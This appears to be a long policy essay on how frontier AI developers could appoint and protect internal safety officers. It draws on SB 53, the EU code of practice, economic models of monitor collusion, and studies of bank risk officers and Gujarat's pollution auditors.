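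OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little a company has to specify. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. It assigns responsibility for complying with SB 53 to a legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC. The head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer (an ordinary CCO) are among the people who may propose changes to the document. The legal department manages updates, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight".

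SB 53 gives the officer more protection through its whistleblower section, which covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes an AI safety officer almost exactly. A developer may not retaliate against such an employee for telling a superior, a colleague with power to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an officer who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation of the act.

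Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report isn't shared with anyone accused in it. The directors will therefore hear of a problem eventually, but a quarterly report could reach them after a model has launched.

If the company fires the officer anyway, the officer faces much the same test in court as Trevor Murray did against UBS. But a California court can issue a temporary order while the case is pending, so the officer might get some relief within weeks rather than years, though only after being dismissed.

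New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely before it took effect, and the clause seems to have disappeared. The rewritten act has no whistleblower section. From January 2027, however, a developer that breaks its published framework should be violating New York law, so the state's general whistleblower statute would cover a safety officer who reported it.

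Illinois chose to strengthen outside checks on developers. Its law, SB 315, is the first in any state to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement doesn't create a position inside the company or protect anyone who holds one. It could still help a safety officer, who could tell the auditor about an ignored warning, and a CEO who expects an audit has some reason to keep safety records in order.

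### The EU code's division of roles

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules for dividing responsibilities. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the act still binds it.

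In the safety chapter, Commitment 8 divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A company can be presumed to comply if it assigns them as follows:

1. Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
2. Ownership of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
3. Support and monitoring goes to at least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
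4. Assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole system works, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

The third role is the closest thing in AI law to a required safety officer. Jared Kaplan would have trouble filling it because he is Anthropic's chief science officer. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power, which is more specific than the "adequate resources" the Sentencing Guidelines call for.

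The code doesn't guarantee the monitoring executive a private meeting with the board or require anyone's consent before the company dismisses the executive. Whoever provides assurance, however, has to report to the board or a similar independent body. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about severe risks, and they are supposed to give risk staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking. Companies can depart from the four-part model if another arrangement suits them. In its published summary, OpenAI names the directors of its Irish subsidiary as the overseers but doesn't say which executive does the monitoring.

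### What the officer can warn the CEO about

Unlike a CCO, an AI safety officer can rarely warn the CEO of prosecution. The officer can now warn of some other consequences, but most are small relative to the size of these companies.

| Who could act | What for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Breaking the published framework, misleading the public about it, or failing to report a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
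| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar breaches | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Breaching the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's attorney general, under the OpenAI agreement | Breaking a commitment, for example by bypassing the safety committee | No set fine; a court would decide |

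OpenAI's revenue had passed a rate of $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to The Next Web, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. If a new model would raise that revenue by 5%, a four-week delay would cost the company about $150 million in sales, so a CEO who thought only about money would pay California's fine and launch. New York's legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations, but even those wouldn't have changed that decision.

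At three percent of $40 billion, the European fine would be $1.2 billion, eight times the cost of the delay. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The fine is the officer's best financial argument for now, but it is weaker than it looks. The Commission would have to show a breach of the act's rather general duties to assess and reduce severe risks, and a company that had signed the code and documented its reasoning would have a respectable defense.

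The penalties in the table also fall on the company. At a listed developer, the officer can also warn executives that they may be personally liable under securities law if they mislead investors about the company's safeguards. This is the closest equivalent to the threat a CCO can make, but it only deters false descriptions of the safeguards.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its Preparedness Framework. In the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators when a launch warrants deeper testing and such help is available and feasible. In the newer framework, which California can enforce, it says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI in effect replies that the two documents serve different purposes.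 When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it described the old one as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be true, but the officer's position is still awkward because the stricter promises carry no direct fine.

### Proposals for internal audit and a protected officer

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has made the most developed case for borrowing from ordinary corporate practice. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he applies a model that banks and many other companies use. In the first line, the people who build and sell the product manage the risks of their own work. In the second, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. A responsible scaling officer would belong in the second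 line if the officer didn't also help to lead research. The EU code's four roles are nearly the same as these three lines plus oversight by the board.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues that internal audit could find risk practices that don't work, inform directors more accurately than executives do, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He presents it as an obvious first step but concedes that it may not be enough.

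Internal audit, set up in the usual way, would also give an AI developer at least one employee who knew about its safety work and whom the CEO couldn't dismiss alone. Schuett's argument doesn't depend on this benefit. Under the profession's standards, the board should approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief audit executive, which is close to what Rule 38a-1 requires for a fund's CCO. At OpenAI, the chief audit executive could tell the Safety and Security Committee that the CEO had overruled the advisory group.

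There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Many banks had three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis, and Schuett acknowledges that there is little solid evidence on how well the approach works. Auditors usually follow an annual plan, while AI developers may release several models within a few months. Few auditors could judge the quality of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and those who could might prefer to work as researchers. An audit team without that skill would end up checking only that the forms were complete. These objections are stronger against having auditors assess the models than against having them tell the board whether anyone ignored a warning, which takes much less technical knowledge.

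*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) also recommends strengthening the second line. It calls for a senior risk officer who can challenge management, alongside internal audit and board oversight. But a more senior officer isn't necessarily better protected from dismissal, since the CEO can usually dismiss senior executives too.

Lawmakers could address that by extending Rule 38a-1's consent requirement to large AI developers. A board that had to approve a safety officer's dismissal would at least have to hear the reason first. The rule would have the least effect at companies whose founder controls the board, and any CEO could respond by choosing an agreeable officer at the outset, unless the board also had to approve the appointment. Companies would also object that safety is a matter of technical judgment and that they need to replace an officer who keeps getting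 it wrong, but the fund rule already allows the board to do that.

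## Theories of when an internal monitor can restrain executives

Whether a board-consent rule would make a safety officer bolder depends on why monitors give way to executives. Economists and legal scholars have several explanations, and each implies a different remedy. For example, protection from dismissal does not help an officer who is never told about problems.

### Buying the supervisor's silence

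One of the earliest models of the problem is Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), which describes an owner, a supervisor and an agent. The owner sees the agent's results but can't tell whether a poor result came from bad conditions or a lack of effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions were good, and can hide that proof but not forge it. The agent wants the proof hidden so that he can take things easy and blame bad luck, so he offers the supervisor part of his gain in return for reporting that there was nothing to find.

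In its simplest form, the condition for an honest report is

R ≥ G

where R is the owner's reward for the proof and G is the most the agent would pay to bury it. If silence is worth $2 million to the agent, a supervisor who cares only about money needs at least $2 million to speak up. An owner who can't afford that can try to shrink G, for example by making the agent's pay depend less on results. Tirole concluded that such side deals can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organization.

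Executives can offer a CCO raises, promotions and an easier time at work, though they rarely pay cash bribes. In Tirole's model the owner sets the supervisor's pay, but at many companies the CEO sets the CCO's pay and can therefore outbid the shareholders with the shareholders' own money. Board approval of the CCO's pay, as at mutual funds, guards against this.

In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) changed the model so that the agent can pay the supervisor to stop looking, which leaves no evidence to hide. They found that the owner can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to turn something up. The danger matters for AI safety officers because testing AI models can take a lot of staff and computing time, and an officer who wants to avoid trouble can order fewer tests.

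Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who watches how hard an agent works. In her model, the possibility of side deals between the two costs the owner nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that other people can verify. A log showing that an AI model gave dangerous help in 3 of 40 attempts is hard information, but the officer's opinion that this is too many is not. An officer who has struck a deal with the CEO can hand over the log and misstate that opinion, and nobody could prove it.

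### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A board can overrule a CEO, but it often has no idea whether it should. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which project is best. A superior who learns enough picks her own favorite. If only the subordinate learns enough, she approves his proposal, since on average it beats a blind guess. If neither does, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the superior's expected payoff is

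E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that he is, B is the value to her of her favorite project and α is the share of B that she gets from his.

If a board's E is 20% and the CEO's e is 90% (both figures are invented), the board makes its own choice 20% of the time and approves the CEO's proposal 72% of the time. If an officer with direct access to the board raises E to 70%, the board approves the CEO's proposal only 27% of the time. With α at one half, the board's expected payoff rises from 56% of B to 83.5%, even though its powers have not changed.

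The calculation holds the CEO's effort constant, but Aghion and Tirole expect that effort to fall. A subordinate who knows his superior will probably overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance which action is wrong and closer monitoring improves behavior. Much of a CCO's work involves such cases. An RSO's decisions are less clear-cut, so experience with CCOs may lead an AI developer to underestimate how much close supervision reduces executives' effort.

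Urgency weakens the board as well. The less time a superior has, the more likely she is to approve a proposal with little or no review. An executive with a doubtful project may therefore gain by presenting it late, though Aghion and Tirole add that a clever superior could treat lateness as a warning and look harder. Overload has the same effect as urgency, which is a problem for part-time directors.

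Aghion and Tirole's model also explains when subordinates volunteer information. A subordinate whom the superior can overrule helps her investigate only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his own best payoff that he would get from her favorite project. So an executive who already knows a lot, and whose aims differ from the board's, will keep quiet. In the basic version of the model, an executive with the final say always gains from a better-informed superior, because she can help him but can't overrule him. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold once money influences the subordinate. If it does hold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which cannot block a release, may hear things that executives would keep from an officer with a veto.

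### Why a strict board may learn less

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, apply a similar idea to a board that both advises the CEO and monitors him. The CEO likes advice, and the advice improves if he tells the directors what he knows. But well-informed directors also interfere more, and he values being in control. He shares his information if

A ≥ Δ × K

where A is his gain from better advice, Δ is the increase in the chance that the board overrules him, and K is the net cost to him when it does. More independent boards monitor harder, so Δ rises with independence.

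Suppose better advice is worth $400,000 to a CEO and losing control would cost him $2 million (again, invented figures). If sharing what he knows with a friendly board raises the chance that it overrules him by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $200,000, so he shares it. If the board is independent and sharing raises that chance by 40 points, the expected cost is $800,000, so he withholds the information. In the full model, the CEO never reveals what he knows once the board's independence exceeds a threshold, so shareholders may do better with a somewhat friendlier board.

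This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants stricter oversight, but it depends on the CEO being the board's main source of information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence isn't enough unless boards also get better access to information. A safety officer who can speak to directors without the CEO's permission provides some of that access, as does Anthropic's rule that the board must receive colleagues' comments along with each Risk Report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it is more dependent on the CEO for information because it has no guaranteed source below that level.

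Companies can also separate advising from monitoring, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. The CEO can then talk freely to his advisers, provided they don't tell the monitors everything. But the monitors hear less if he values control highly. Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders still prefer the split when the CEO values control enough, because a single board would have to become very lenient to keep him talking.

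### One officer's decision

All these models treat the monitor or the executive as someone who weighs gains against losses. The same can be done for the safety officer from the first section, who wants to delay a launch by four weeks. She objects if

V > p × C + W + L

V is the most the monitor would pay out of her own pocket to stop the harm. The chance that the CEO fires her for objecting is p, and C is what dismissal would cost her. W is the pay he would withhold if she stayed, and L is what the delay would cost her as a shareholder.

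The numbers here are invented. She puts V at $1 million. She thinks she has a 30% chance of being dismissed, which would cost her $2 million in salary and prospects. The CEO would cut her bonus by $300,000. Her $5 million of company shares would lose 4% of their value.

| Arrangement | Dismissal (p × C) | Withheld pay (W) | Loss on shares (L) | Total | Does she object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
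| No protection | $600,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | No |
| Removal protection, so p falls to 5% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Removal protection, but the CEO cuts her pay further | $100,000 | $750,000 | $200,000 | $1,050,000 | No |
| Board-set pay only | $600,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Removal protection and board-set pay | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
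| Both protections, but she owns $25 million of shares | $100,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | No |

Removal protection or board-set pay is enough by itself if the CEO doesn't adapt. But he can undo removal protection by cutting the officer's pay, and he can undo board-set pay by becoming more willing to fire her. With board-set pay and a 45% chance of dismissal, her total cost is back to $1.1 million. The two protections work much better together. Neither offsets a large shareholding by the officer, which is a particular concern when she is a founder.

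Who appoints the officer matters as much as the factors above. If the CEO picks someone who values stopping the launch at only $250,000, that officer stays silent in every row of the table.

The table also assumes that an objection always works. If the officer can only advise and has a 20% chance of persuading the CEO, the expected benefit of objecting falls to $200,000 and the expected loss on her original shares falls to $40,000. With removal protection alone, objecting costs her $440,000 in total, more than the benefit, so she stays silent. With board-set pay as well, the total cost is $140,000, less than the benefit, so she speaks up. An officer without a veto therefore needs more protection than one with a veto.

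Real people don't make this calculation so precisely. Friendship with the CEO may keep an officer silent in cases where the table predicts speaking up, and pride may have the opposite effect. Shareholders also have something to lose from a disaster, which would raise V. The exercise is mainly useful for showing which protections depend on each other.

### Programs that companies keep for show

The models assume that somebody at the top wants the monitor to succeed. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec questioned that assumption in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), arguing that compliance programs may largely be window dressing that wins a company leniency and a good reputation without reducing misconduct. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and a court can't easily tell afterwards whether the program worked.

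Krawiec gives two reasons why a company might want a compliance program that fails. The first is that breaking the law can be profitable if penalties are low or the authorities miss many offenses. The second is that managers may gain from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses. She also points out that lawyers and compliance consultants, who have services to sell, help decide what counts as an "effective" program in practice. Honest companies lose as well, because they have to buy the same costly programs in case an employee breaks the law anyway.

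She thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. Langevoort's *Cultures of Compliance* explains useless programs less cynically and suggests that companies adopt common practices more from pressure to conform than from hard evidence that the practices work.

Defenders of leniency reasonably reply that a company facing the full penalty for every crime it uncovers has a reason not to look for any, so some reward for looking is necessary. Courts have also been far less lenient than Krawiec feared, at least in granting credit for compliance programs under the Sentencing Guidelines. But prosecutors usually decide whether large companies receive leniency, and they have the same difficulty telling a real program from an imitation.

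It is better to give credit for features that are hard to fake, such as board control over the chief compliance officer's pay and dismissal. Krawiec's argument is therefore a strong objection to giving credit for training and codes of conduct, but a much weaker objection to giving credit for independence.

### Taking compliance away from the lawyers

Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, doubts that independence is the right goal. Some government agencies had required companies caught breaking the law to appoint a CCO who didn't report to the general counsel. The usual argument for this is that lawyers owe loyalty to the company as their client and so can't freely report its misconduct. DeStefano suggested in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014) that this separation might not make companies more open or law-abiding, and might distract them from changing their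 culture.

Her later article for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession explains how this could happen. General counsels took decades to win a place among the top executives. Promoting a deputy general counsel to CCO does not give that person the same influence, and the CEO may keep listening to the general counsel. The new CCO may also hear less. Several compliance officers told her that colleagues were afraid to invite them to meetings because conversations with them lacked the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer.

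Separating the CCO from the legal department can also help a company keep legal advice confidential. When the same person gives legal and compliance advice, a court may refuse to treat the advice as privileged, meaning protected from disclosure. If a separate CCO asks the legal department a question, the company can more easily argue that the answer was legal advice.

DeStefano presents these points as hypotheses, and her interviewees were not a random sample. Some of her evidence supports the other side. She cites research by Robert Rosen and colleagues which found that companies take legal risk more seriously when a lawyer runs compliance. The same research found that lawyers follow the company's lead, so at a company that isn't committed to compliance, they don't promote it and may even help the company resist regulation. Separation may therefore do the most good at companies like that,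 and the most harm at companies that are already committed to compliance.

Others would keep the separate department and raise its rank. An article on JD Supra argues that the CCO should rank at least as high as the finance chief and the general counsel. That would address DeStefano's complaint about empty titles only if the CEO also treated the CCO as equal to those two officers.

### Where the predictions differ

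If a regulator gave every CCO removal protection and changed nothing else, more of them would object, according to the simple calculation above. Tirole's model is less encouraging, because a CEO who can't fire the CCO can still pay for silence. If he is right, objections should increase mainly where the board also controls the CCO's pay, and CEOs elsewhere should start using bonuses instead of dismissals to keep CCOs quiet. Krawiec's argument implies that misconduct would hardly change wherever it remained profitable.

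The theories also differ on rank and board access. If DeStefano is right, a senior CCO whom the CEO trusts should prevent more misconduct than a junior one who reports to the board. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a reporting line to the board is valuable only if the officer has information to report, so the line should have the largest effect where the officer has independent access to test results, transaction records or other evidence.

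Adams and Ferreira, like DeStefano, expect independence to reduce what a monitor learns. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the CEO withholds information from people who might overrule him, whereas in DeStefano's account, colleagues withhold it from people they regard as outsiders. Comparing an insider who has a veto with an outsider who can only advise would distinguish the two explanations. Adams and Ferreira's reasoning suggests that the outsider would hear more, and DeStefano's suggests that the insider would.

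These theories are hard to test, partly because companies choose their own monitors. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, who surveyed research on boards, suggest reading many such studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what those directors then do. The same caution applies to compliance officers. A company with nothing to hide risks little by protecting its CCO, so finding less misconduct at companies with protected CCOs would not prove that the protection worked. A rule that a regulator imposes on every company at once would be a fairer test, as would an experiment that assigns the protection at random.

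## Statistical studies and experiments on monitor independence

Two tests come close to that ideal. After the 2008 financial crisis, new US rules forced some large banks to appoint a chief risk officer. Researchers compared them with banks that already had one and found that the new officers didn't make their banks measurably safer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists chose factories at random and took away their power to pick and pay their own pollution auditors, and the auditors became far more honest. Neither test involved CCOs. The rest of the evidence on bank risk officers comes from comparing banks that chose their own arrangements, which makes it much harder to interpret.

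### Why bank risk officers are easier to study

A CCO's success is hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that didn't happen or that nobody found. If a weak CCO at one company uncovers two violations a year and a strong CCO at another uncovers nine, the second company looks worse on paper.

Evidence is better on bank chief risk officers (CROs) than on CCOs, because a CRO's failures usually show up as losses on the bank's loans and in its share price, whether or not anyone at the bank admits to a mistake. Like CCOs, CROs have to restrain colleagues whose bonuses grow with the risks they take.

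### Rank and pay at 72 banks

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) uses annual filings to give 72 listed US bank holding companies a yearly score for the strength of their risk management from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six items in the score concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the CEO's. A bank also scores higher if the board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with a background in finance, and if that committee meets more often than average.

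Their main outcome is "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% across all banks and years.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. Across banks, a score one standard deviation higher (a fairly large but not unusual difference) went with 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the figure was 13.2%. For a bank worth $10 billion on the stock market, a 13.2% reduction would lower the average loss on a very bad day from $470 million to about $408 million.

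The scores from 2005 and 2006 also predicted how banks did in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk, and higher-scoring banks had fewer bad loans and higher profits. The link between higher scores and smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis faded once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

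It is less clear which part of the score matters. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. Higher relative pay was associated with higher profits during the crisis. The committee's experience and activity were associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better stock returns. Over the whole period, relative pay predicted lower tail risk across banks, but neither measure predicted lower tail risk within the same bank over time.

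The pay figures are also rough. Companies have to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated pay as just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. They argue, reasonably, that this makes a link between strong risk management and low risk harder to find, since the true pay was probably lower.

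Mortgage lending provides some support. Before the crisis, many lenders sold their loans to investors soon after making them, so they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. Ellul and Yerramilli describe the result as lower default rates at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Keys and colleagues also found that the more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, and they warned against assuming that stricter regulation would help.

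Both studies measure how much a risk officer earns, while Rule 38a-1 and the other pay protections concern who decides that pay. A risk officer with a large bonus that the CEO could cancel at any time would score well on Ellul and Yerramilli's measure. High pay probably indicates that the bank takes the officer seriously, but it doesn't make the officer independent.

### Seven banks against six

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined the reporting line directly. From a sample of 372 US banks, they identified whom the chief risk officer (CRO) reported to at 85 of the larger ones. They then compared the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008, controlling for size, capital, lending and several board features.

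The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its stock market value after July 2007. With other factors held constant, banks whose CRO reported to the board did 24 percentage points better than the comparison group, and banks whose CRO reported to the CEO did 28 points worse, a gap of 52 points. Return on equity showed the same pattern. It was about 10 points higher when the CRO reported to the board and about 17 points lower when the CRO reported to the CEO.

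These effects are almost too large to believe, and they come from very few banks. The CRO reported to the board at seven banks and to the CEO at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement, and some probably had no CRO at all. If two of the seven did well in the crisis because they had never made many risky loans, the estimate could be far too high. Aebi and colleagues ran further checks, but these added no banks to either small group. The result held under other definitions of the crisis and of performance. It also held when they controlled for how each bank had done in the 1998 financial crisis, which left 75 banks in the sample.

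A difference in rank can't easily explain the gap. According to their figures, all six CROs who reported to the CEO were on the bank's executive board, as were five of the seven who reported to the directors. A seat on the executive board by itself had no clear relation to returns in the crisis. This fits the Sentencing Guidelines' distinction between giving an officer a high title and giving the officer access to the board.

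Aebi and colleagues also found that having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, while frequent meetings were associated with better ones. In their main estimate, a committee had to meet about six or seven times a year to offset the disadvantage. A committee's existence is unlikely to harm a bank, so the more likely explanation is that some banks set one up for show, or because they already knew they were taking large risks.

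The share of independent directors on a bank's board had either no clear relation to its crisis returns or a negative one, and the same was true of directors with experience as bank or insurance executives. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. If so, reporting directly to the board helps a CRO most when the directors want to hear about danger. Aebi and colleagues also warn that a powerful CRO may lower a bank's returns in good years, which is when a CEO would be most tempted to weaken the position.

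### Careful banks choose strong officers

None of these comparisons proves that the officers reduced the losses. Cautious banks may lose less whatever their risk officers do, and they may also be more likely to appoint strong officers. Researchers would then find smaller losses at banks with strong officers even if the officers had no effect.

The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take more risk may hire a strong CRO to control that risk, which would make strong CROs look dangerous. Ellul and Yerramilli found some signs of this. Banks had higher scores if they had less capital, traded more derivatives or paid the CEO in ways that rewarded risk.

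They used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test which pattern was more common. The banks with the worst losses in 1998 had lower scores than others in the following decade, and their scores rose no faster. If banks strengthened risk management when they needed it, these banks should have improved the most. The result suggests that some banks are persistently careless and have weak risk officers as a result.

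Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of such lasting differences, but not the effect of a change in attitude, as when a new CEO cuts risk and promotes the CRO in the same year. To deal with that, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. Those banks' improvements should reflect outside pressure to improve but not the bank's own attitude. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. The method is sensible but not conclusive, because banks of similar size may have changed in other ways at the same time, for example in response to a 1999 law that let them enter new businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk management reduces risk and that changing attitudes affect both risk management and risk, and they say the two effects are very hard to separate.

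Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used an index of the same kind to compare banks run by "materialistic" CEOs with other banks. They found that risk management was weaker under materialistic CEOs, and that it weakened after a materialistic CEO took over from one who was not. This makes a CRO's effect harder to measure, since the same CEO may also increase the bank's risks directly. It also shows why independence matters, because the strength of the monitor seems to depend partly on the character of the person being monitored. Removal protection and board-set pay are meant to prevent that dependence.

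### Risk officers required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it helped researchers get around the problem that banks usually choose their own risk oversight. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a separate board risk committee chaired by an independent director. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported to both the CEO and the committee. Some banks therefore got a committee or a CRO that they would probably not have chosen.

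In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that already met the committee and CRO requirement in 2010 with banks that had to change to meet it. Both groups faced the rest of the new regulation, so a larger fall in risk among the banks that had to change would suggest that the committee or the CRO had helped.

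They found no such fall. Average risk fell in both groups after 2010, but by no more at the 14 banks that had to add a committee than at the 38 that already had one. Banks that had to appoint a CRO did worse. Daily swings in their share prices were larger than the comparison with other banks would predict, by about 23% of a typical bank's swings.

That last result is based on only four banks that had to appoint a CRO. Risk had also risen more sharply during the crisis at the 19 banks in the comparison group, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the harmful effect was no longer statistically significant.

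They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, since a bank with $11 billion in assets should be much like one with $9 billion except for the law. Risk didn't change noticeably at the threshold. They couldn't do the same for CROs because only three banks near the $50 billion threshold qualified.

The study tested whether having a CRO lowers risk, not whether a strong or protected CRO does, so it doesn't show that independence is ineffective. Banks' public filings didn't show whether the new CROs really reported to the committee, and a bank could comply by giving the title to someone with little influence. The rules also required the CRO to report to the CEO as well as the committee. In the study by Aebi and colleagues, banks whose CRO reported to the CEO had the worst returns.

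The study is still a serious warning for anyone who wants to require AI developers to have a safety officer, because a company that doesn't want one can fill the post without changing much else. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also point out that honest oversight may lead some companies to take more risk, because they are more confident they can manage it.

### Risk officers who favored risk

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, offer a more troubling explanation of why CROs may fail. They studied the derivatives that the 157 largest US banks held between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. According to a University of Toronto summary, banks with a CRO used the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives, substantially more than other banks did.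 They used older and safer kinds no more than other banks did.

The three sociologists suggest two reasons. One is that risk managers had changed what they thought their job was. They lost influence in the prosperous 1990s and won it back by promising to increase profits for a given amount of risk, rather than simply to prevent losses. When banks promoted them, they recommended the new derivatives for this purpose. The other is that appointing a CRO may have made other managers less careful, because risk now seemed to be somebody else's job.

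The problem of choice affects this study too, because a bank that expected to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO first. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008, but the whole market for them was growing very quickly. Pernell also mentions that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble. The result doesn't directly contradict that of Ellul and Yerramilli, because a bank can hold more derivatives without losing more money.

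If the first explanation is right, though, removal protection and board-set pay would not have helped much, because they protect officers who want to object, and these CROs agreed with the traders. An AI developer could have the same problem with a safety officer who had spent a career building models and saw the job mainly as finding a way to release them. To prevent this, someone other than the CEO would have to ask candidates, before one is appointed, what they think the job is for.

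### Auditors whom the factory couldn't choose

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change that system for two years. They divided 473 factories at random, leaving 240 under the old rules and putting 233 under new ones. The new rules had four parts:

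1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant.

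The factories' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

A random draw assigned factories to groups, so careful factories couldn't have chosen the stricter system. This makes the experiment much better evidence of cause and effect than any of the bank studies. It also measures both things that matter, namely whether the monitor told the truth and whether the people being monitored then behaved better.

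The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest. Random assignment meant that a factory couldn't choose a friendly auditor or drop an honest one, so it combined independent appointment with something close to protection from removal. The central fund also made auditors' pay independent of the factory. But the repeated measurements alone might have scared many auditors into honesty, and the accuracy bonus rewarded it directly.

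A later experiment by the same four economists suggests that more monitoring is not enough. The regulator increased its own inspections of randomly chosen factories in Gujarat, but those factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers argued that inspectors were already choosing to visit the worst polluters, so the extra random visits mostly went to factories where there was less to find. Giving a safety officer a bigger staff may therefore achieve little unless the officer can decide what to investigate.

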